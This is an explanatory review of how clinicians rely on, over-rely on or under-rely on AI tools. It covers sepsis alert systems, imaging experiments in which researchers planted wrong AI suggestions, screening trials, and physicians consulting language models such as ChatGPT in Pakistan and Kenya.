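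These figures don't directly measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Some of the 5,300 patients may have avoided sepsis because a doctor confirmed the alert and treated them early. Some of the 2,200 may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician looked, and may have been treated a few hours later. Even so, rejecting more than a quarter of correct alerts is a serious problem when an hour's delay matters.

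Clinicians were more likely to reject a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, which is understandable, although a second opinion should help most in unusual cases. They were also more likely to reject correct alerts on evening and night shifts, which suggests that their reliance on the system depended partly on how busy they were. They took longer to evaluate alerts after a day with many of them, so they had some alert fatigue even though they liked the system.

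Henry and colleagues say that the high response rate was sustained at all five hospitals over the two years. Clinicians who had recently handled an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours, which suggests that experience helped. But experience may not be the cause, because people who are willing to use such tools will have both more past use and more future use. Published studies mostly give a single response rate for the whole period. A monthly record of each clinician's responses, along with the share of their earlier alerts that proved false, would show whether trust was growing or declining.

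### Whether TREWS saved lives

Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that, among patients with sepsis flagged by the TREWS alert system, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others and were less likely to die. Scientific American reported that the results suggested TREWS had reduced mortality, and Mirugwe says they came from a prospective trial at several hospitals.

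The study was prospective but did not randomize which patients got a prompt response. Clinicians decided that, and whatever made them quick or slow may also have affected whether the patient survived. Suppose TREWS has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of dying, while 400 are harder to diagnose and have a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the difficult ones. The prompt group then has 480 obvious and 120 difficult cases, of whom 72 die, or 12%. The slow group has 120 obvious and 280 difficult cases, of whom 68 die, or 17%. The death rate is 29% lower in the prompt group, even though prompt confirmation had no effect.

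The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were and how they presented, which should remove some of this bias. But they could adjust only for what the records contained. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey or confused before anyone writes it down. A short-staffed ward may also be slow both to answer alerts and to give other care.

A benefit is still plausible, because faster antibiotics should save some lives and clinicians did act sooner on the alerts they confirmed. Randomly choosing which wards receive alerts would give much stronger evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes such a trial of another machine learning alert, in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% without it. Clinicians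 did act on the warning, but the improvement was much smaller than the TREWS comparison might lead a hospital to expect.

Studies have found similar results for sepsis alerts in general, many of which use simple rules rather than machine learning. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had an alert. But hospitals often introduce alerts along with training and new treatment procedures, so the software may account for only part of the difference.

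### Sepsis Watch at Duke

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes how nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina relayed a model's predictions to emergency doctors. The system, Sepsis Watch, used a neural network to predict every hour whether each emergency patient would develop sepsis within four hours. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the results on a tablet, where a red card meant high risk and a black card meant that the patient already met the criteria for sepsis. For either colour, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the doctor in charge. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse checked that the tests and treatment went ahead.

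A phone call is harder to ignore than a pop-up window, and the nurse could screen out some alerts that made no sense. She could also show the doctor that she had done some work on the case. One nurse said she would do this by opening a call with a detail from the chart.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. Doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they brought no new information, and some at first feared that disagreeing could expose them to a lawsuit. Nurses were uneasy about calling doctors they didn't know to discuss patients they hadn't seen. They often waited for more information to appear in the record, which used up some of the extra time the early warning provided.

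Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, and the nurses trusted the model more. The two groups saw different parts of its record. The nurses followed patients over time, sometimes meeting them again in intensive care, and received figures on the programme's performance. The doctors mostly noticed the calls that gave them no new information and the patients the model had missed. One doctor said that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them.

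Several doctors asked to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught. This would have filled a gap in their knowledge, but seeing only the model's successes would have made them trust it too much. The hospital could instead have sent them every case in which they and the model had disagreed, with the outcome, including those in which the doctor was right.

The doctors also thought that Sepsis Watch would be more useful to trainees, or in hospitals that see less sepsis. Staff in England said something similar in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, and junior clinicians reported that alerts gave them more confidence to investigate. It can be appropriate for experts to rely on alerts less, since they have less to gain if they already recognize most cases. But the doctors' belief that they rarely missed sepsis was untested, and they were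 asking to see the cases they had missed.

### Trust without knowledge of machine learning

Few users of either system understood how it worked. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals. Some believed that TREWS checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. TREWS had instead learned from past patients which combinations of measurements and medical history indicate risk. They used it despite the misunderstanding, and said that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would not change their decisions.

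Clinicians relied partly on their experience with cases. When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some said they would need to see a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. Such a case is memorable, but it is weak evidence of how often the system is right. The 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS evaluated an average of about 14 alerts each in two years. A typical user would see three or four correct alerts if one in four is right and about two if one in eight is right, a difference that chance could easily hide.

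Recommendations from colleagues can make up for some of this, because a department head may know of hundreds of cases. Many of the clinicians said they used TREWS because a colleague or their department head had endorsed it, or because they had seen how its developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the doctor's own. This is a better question than whether a colleague likes the tool, since the Epic model did well in its developer's tests but badly at Michigan. The reliability of an endorsement depends on the evidence behind it, and clinicians could have seen the Epic model's adoption by hundreds of hospitals as an endorsement.

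The freedom to disagree with TREWS also mattered. The doctors described it as a "second pair of eyes" and said they would follow their own judgment when they disagreed with it. They also felt they had information it lacked. One doctor said it "can't help you with what it can't see". Dietvorst similarly found that people accept a model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts. The sepsis doctors had better reason to want that freedom than his participants, who had no information that the model lacked.

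The developers made disagreement easier to settle by holding back each alert until there was a sign of organ trouble that a doctor could check, as users had asked. This sacrificed some of the early warning that is the main reason to have a prediction, so that people would act on the alerts. An alert two hours ahead that leads to treatment is more useful than one six hours ahead that everyone dismisses. But a hospital that delays its alerts may never find out whether its staff could have learned to trust the earlier ones.

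These interviews took place in two hospitals whose staff had helped shape the systems, and four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had worked on the design of Sepsis Watch. Staff in a hospital that adopts a vendor's product without helping to shape it may judge it less favorably.

### Showing clinicians what raised the score

Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association whom Smith quotes, gives explanations more weight. She thinks users adopted TREWS because it showed them which factors had triggered an alert. Her view is partly compatible with the interviews. A doctor who knows that an alert came from low blood pressure and a rising lactate level knows what to check at the bedside, even if she doesn't know how the system combined them.

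SHAP, a common method for producing such a list, uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model gives an average patient a risk of 10%. This patient's lactate level alone would raise the estimate to 20%, the pulse alone would raise it to 14%, and both together raise it to 40%. Lactate adds 10 percentage points if it is considered first and 26 if second, an average of 18. The pulse adds 4 or 20, an average of 12. The two averages add up to the 30 points that separate this patient from the average patient. With more measurements, SHAP averages each one's contribution over every possible order.

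Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) studied a sepsis tool authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers the tool's screen with and without SHAP values. Each participant assessed eight real cases. Participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments, and in all 240 they said the values improved their understanding of how the tool had reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with the values.

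Clinicians can read such a display and like it, but the study didn't measure whether it improved their decisions. SHAP values explain why the model gave a score, whether or not the score is right. If a patient's pulse is fast because she has just walked down the corridor, the display will correctly show that her pulse raised the score. A nurse who knows about the walk can then discount the alert, but one who doesn't may find the alert more convincing because of the explanation. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to include wrong alerts and count how many people followed them with and without the explanation.

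Explanations could be especially useful for showing when a model's warnings reflect what clinicians already suspect. If "blood culture ordered" were at the top of the list of factors, the Duke doctor would know that the order had prompted the call, and that the call did not independently support his or her suspicion.

Clinicians also need to know how much a result should change their estimate of a patient's risk. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which sorts patients into four risk levels and gives the strength of the evidence for each. A "very high" result multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8.3, so a doctor who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to about 48%. By the Michigan counts, an alert from the first Epic model multiplied the odds by only about 1.9, which would raise her estimate from 10% to 18%. Both calculations assume that the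 tool has used evidence she hasn't already counted. If she put the chance at 10% because of the same lactate result that raised the score, she should change her estimate by less.

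## Doctors reading images with right and wrong AI suggestions

Staff who receive a sepsis warning may never learn whether it was right. Researchers who study medical images can avoid this problem by using images whose correct reading they already know. They can then mix wrong advice with right advice and measure both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same doctors.

### Wrong suggestions planted among mammograms

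In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The system's suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

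| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for five months on average, and the very experienced group for almost 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch says he had expected wrong AI suggestions to mislead less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

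The inexperienced radiologists had some reason to defer to the system. They typically rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. It had also just been right ten times in a row. Someone who initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely should, after that streak, expect it to be right 92% of the time. It was right for only 70% of the next 40 mammograms. The experiment tested how doctors treat a tool that does well at first and then starts to fail, which is harder to notice than a tool that is mediocre from the start.

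Radiologists in all three groups also rejected good advice, choosing the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. If the percentages in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% of them right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have gotten 70% right, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by always following the system, even with so many planted errors.

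The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because part of it comes from the benefit of right advice. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. The radiologists read no mammograms without the system, so there is no baseline for separating these effects.

### Separating bad advice from hard images

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, who diagnosed each eardrum as normal, infected or having fluid behind it. The participants then diagnosed the same images again with probabilities from an invented AI, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the images.

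| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 images with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 images with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |

With the AI, participants scored 58 points lower on the three images with wrong advice than on the others. They had already scored 26 points lower on those three before seeing the AI, because the images were harder. The advice accounted for the other 32 points, raising scores by 16 when it was right and lowering them by 16 when it was wrong.

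It is unclear how much experience protects doctors from wrong advice. Participants with at least 11 years of clinical work fell from 56% to 36% on the three images, and medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors finished higher mainly because they had started higher. However, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a large difference between groups when the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the difference is suggestive at best.

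### Why image explanations did not protect doctors

One proposed safeguard is to show doctors which part of an image influenced the AI, so that they can reject a suggestion based on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

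Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations may have helped a little, but the difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could easily be due to chance.

The explanations revealed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density has nothing to do with the three diagnoses. But a highlighted patch shows only where the model detected something, not what it inferred. A doctor has to notice that the patch covers bone and then decide that this discredits the prediction. The experts who found that a crop model responded wrongly to heat had an easier job, because they had written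 down their expectations beforehand and only had to examine the model.

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be chance. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies that covered explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these improved understanding or accuracy, but 22 reported that some formats added mental effort or made people rely too much on the AI.

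### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave accurate AI advice too little weight. The 227 participants read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each possible finding. The researchers varied whether each radiologist saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

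The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Distrust does not seem to explain the result, since only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

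Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with a formula that can be written as

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26.

A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. Both exponents would be 1 for an ideal reader, so an exponent of 0.26 means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI probabilities too little weight.

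The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose one in five patients has fluid in the lungs, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with fluid, so her odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also predicts 50%, but it used the same shadow, so its prediction adds no new evidence and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%, because she has counted the shadow twice. With the exponent of 0.26, the second factor shrinks from 4 to 1.4, and she ends at 59%.

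If the AI's prediction instead reflects a different, equally strong sign that she had overlooked, the right answer is 80%, but the same formula again puts her at 59%. She reacts to the AI the same way in both cases, which is too strongly in the first and too weakly in the second.

Double counting can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. If she thinks the chance of fluid is 50% and the AI gives 40%, the AI's figure is still twice the usual rate of 20%. If she treats it as fresh evidence of fluid, she raises her estimate to 56%. But if the AI has assessed the same shadow more accurately than she has, she should lower her estimate. This may be why mid-range AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate, while predictions close to zero made them more accurate. Overall, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

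### Both errors in the same doctors

Doctors also rejected correct AI advice in a study of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) used data from 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera. The endoscopists judged videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In 16% of all decisions, the doctor gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right.

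Roser et al. and Hedman et al. both published counts of individual decisions, so readers can compare the two kinds of error in the same people.

| | Eardrum images | Barrett's videos |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong: doctor switched to a wrong answer | 174 of 322 (54%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
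| Wrong final answers despite right advice | 1,030 | 165 |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy of doctors with AI | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 86% | 85% |

(Hedman and colleagues report 75% for doctors with AI, which doesn't match their count of decisions.)

When the AI contradicted them, the doctors in the eardrum study changed their answers about half the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. The endoscopists were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, rejecting correct advice caused many more errors than accepting wrong advice.

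This largely explains why researchers can find both over-reliance and under-reliance among doctors. Doctors who follow half of the advice that contradicts their own reading will seem too trusting in a study that focuses on planted errors and too sceptical in one with an accurate AI, even if they behave the same way in both.

The endoscopists' final answer contradicted the AI 220 times. They were right in 55 of those cases, or 25%, and would have needed to be right in more than half to improve on the AI. Always accepting the AI's answer would have raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, which is a large gain. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have led to correct assessments in about 16% more cases, but that figure doesn't subtract the 55 cases in which the doctors were right to disagree.

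In interviews, endoscopists who had disregarded the AI often could not say why, except that its advice "did not feel right". The steadiness of the AI's highlight was a more useful clue. The highlight was steady for more than three seconds in 82% of the cases in which they corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those in which they made one. Doctors who deferred more readily to steady highlights might have accepted more good advice without accepting more bad advice.

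### Beating the better of the two

Whether AI helps depends on the comparison. The endoscopists did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Of the 140 health care studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported favourable results for people working with AI. Most of the comparisons were with people working alone. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which the combination of people and AI rarely achieved its full potential.

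*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and applied a stricter test, comparing people using AI with the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing the AI's mistakes.

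In Agarwal's experiment, an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would still have done better than the AI alone, ranking a random patient with a finding above one without it 88% of the time rather than 85%. But the radiologists did not combine the evidence well, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be better to send most cases either to the AI alone, when it is confident, or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

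Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, also argues for separate roles for radiologists and AI in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he says in a press release from RSNA (2025). But the case for separate roles depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. They did not test whether training could teach radiologists to do so.

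### What simulated reading leaves out

Experiments can't show how much harm wrong advice does in practice, because that depends on how often the advice is wrong. The planted advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and 14% of the eardrum images. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the inexperienced radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 77%, only three points lower than if every suggestion were right. But doctors who rarely see an error may become worse at catching one.

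Disease is also much more common in these tests than in ordinary practice. Slightly more than half of the Barrett's videos showed cancer or precancerous changes, whereas screening finds breast cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. A doctor who expects to find disease in every other video may search differently from one who expects nearly every result to be normal.

Lack of effort is a less serious concern, at least in Agarwal's experiment, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients.

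### Five years of AI in one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an American hospital system that began using AI in 2019 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then changed little. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

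The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The records can't show which, because they contain no independent reading of each scan. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on about 10% of scans both before and after the AI arrived, so a large rise in false diagnoses is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Experts could settle the question by rereading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output. If most of the flags that radiologists rejected in the first year marked real clots, their later agreement was an improvement.

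After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Some of the extreme rates probably come from radiologists who read few scans, but differences this large suggest that at least some radiologists were relying on the AI too much or too little.

The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who rarely did it and those who did it most. A radiologist who rejects an alert may therefore have either ignored the AI or examined its evidence closely.

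### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening gave individual radiologists less choice about how much to rely on the AI. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. A fixed rule assigned two radiologists to the mammograms with the highest score and one to the rest. The radiologists still made the diagnosis.

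Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarizes the results, the last of which came out in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

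Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group. This arrangement could have done harm if the AI gave a low score to a mammogram that showed cancer, because only one radiologist would then read it. The best check on this is the number of cancers that appear between screenings. These were slightly less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them sooner may have helped some women, but others may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

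The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how well radiologists judged the AI's suggestions. They may have accepted some wrong ones and rejected some right ones, as doctors did in the experiments. The arrangement still found more cancers with less work, which suggests AI can be useful even if doctors rely on it imperfectly.

### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it.

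Doctors who get used to AI help may do worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it regularly. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have searched less actively because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. The mix of patients may also have changed. If doctors began to use AI mainly for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further study. In the Barrett's experiment, taking the AI away reduced the doctors' confidence but not their accuracy, though they had not used it long enough for their skills to fade.

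A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare them all without it. Hospitals could also check how doctors perform without AI by switching it off for a random sample of colonoscopies each month, though doctors would probably miss some adenomas that the AI would have helped them find.

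## Physicians consulting language models

Large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and write a reply to whatever the user types. A doctor might ask one what is most likely causing a fever, what dose of a drug to give a child, or whether a treatment plan is missing anything. An AI that reads mammograms, by contrast, answers the same question about every image, so researchers can count how often it is right.

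This makes it harder to know how far to trust the answers. No single figure sums up a language model's accuracy the way average track error does for a hurricane model, because a model that is good at naming rare diseases may be wrong about which drugs a clinic stocks. Its answer can also depend on how the doctor words the question and what she leaves out. The model usually gives fluent reasons, whether or not the answer is right. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Companies also release new versions often, which makes past experience a weaker guide, as happened with DeepMind's hurricane model.

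### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested how a chatbot's wrong advice affects physicians' diagnoses. The researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual sources. Half of them got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

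Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The two scores in the first row differ by 11.6 points, but the adjusted difference is 14. The adjusted figure is larger because it comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups, which had only 22 physicians each. For example, suppose physicians with good advice score 90% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, and that easy cases make up 50% of those the first group completes and 62% of those the second group completes. With equally good advice, the second group would score 2.4 points higher,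 so a true loss of 14 points would appear as 11.6.

The 14-point loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it is an average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors also affected only those physicians, their loss on the three cases was about 40 points.

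The physicians could have checked the advice against other sources, so those who accepted wrong advice were relying on ChatGPT too much. All of them had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Every group also used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than none. The advice contained a higher share of errors than in the mammogram experiment, which made this a severe test.

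### What readers can tell from an answer

A doctor could avoid much of this harm if wrong answers looked different from right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell them apart. They showed 301 people recruited online 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or short trivia questions.

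The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, not much better than guessing. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that did not reach the reader. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

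Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in an answer without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who asks a chatbot to justify its diagnosis may therefore be persuaded by a fuller justification even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct than those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

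Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Doctors answering medical questions should do better than the readers in this study, because they can draw on their own knowledge. The study also used older models from OpenAI and Google, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence. The models were right only about half to two thirds of the time, so readers saw far more errors than they would from a good adviser. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) suggests that larger models may be better at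 judging their own accuracy, which would make their confidence more useful, but only if it was communicated to users.

### Warning lights for doubtful advice

The Pakistani researchers' next study was designed to test a warning for physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial registration updated in March 2026, describes a randomized trial with 50 planned participants and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention anchors physicians' expectations to the model's baseline accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

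A general accuracy figure can correct a physician who trusts the model too much or too little overall. Unlike a signal that changes from case to case, it doesn't help her decide which suggestions to doubt.

One way to produce such a signal is to ask several other models to rate each suggestion and average their ratings. How well this works depends on how many of the adviser's mistakes the other models share. Suppose 10 of an adviser's 100 suggestions are wrong, and the light turns red for 9 of the 90 right ones. It might also turn red for 8 of the 10 wrong ones if the other models make different mistakes, but for only 2 if they share most of the adviser's.

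| | Wrong suggestions under a green light | Wrong suggestions under a red light |
|---|---|---|
| Models make different mistakes | 2 of 83 (2%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Models share most mistakes | 8 of 89 (9%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

In the first row, the physician can use the light to decide where to spend her time. She still shouldn't reject every red suggestion, since about half of them are right. In the second row, a green light lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 9%. A physician who takes it as confirmation from several independent advisers will be too confident.

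Different language models are likely to make the same mistakes because companies train them on much of the same text. The models also receive the same description of the patient. If nobody has recorded that she takes a blood thinner, none of them can take it into account.

Planted errors can make other models seem better at catching an adviser's mistakes than they are. When a researcher replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, other models may spot the change easily because they would not make that mistake themselves. They are more likely to miss the adviser's natural mistakes, because they may make the same ones. A fair test would include errors the adviser made on its own.

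A signal that models disagree can also lead physicians to rely on them too little. Models may disagree most about difficult cases, which are often the ones where the physician is also likely to be wrong. If she responds to the signal by returning to her first guess, she may reject the best available answer. The signal would be more useful as a reason to order a test or call a specialist.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

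Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model with real patients since 2024. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. The company's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's models to review the notes the officers type during a visit.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians' use of a language model tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. At first, clinicians had to click a button to get its advice. In interviews, some said they had initially doubted the tool's value or feared it would replace them, and that their trust grew with training, help from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Clinicians mostly found its advice accurate, but it sometimes recommended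 drugs that were not available in Kenya, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

Some clinicians used AI Consult only when a case seemed complicated, which left out cases that only seemed simple. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one, a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A later version of AI Consult, which runs automatically, flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect, which Njeri said she would have missed on any other day.

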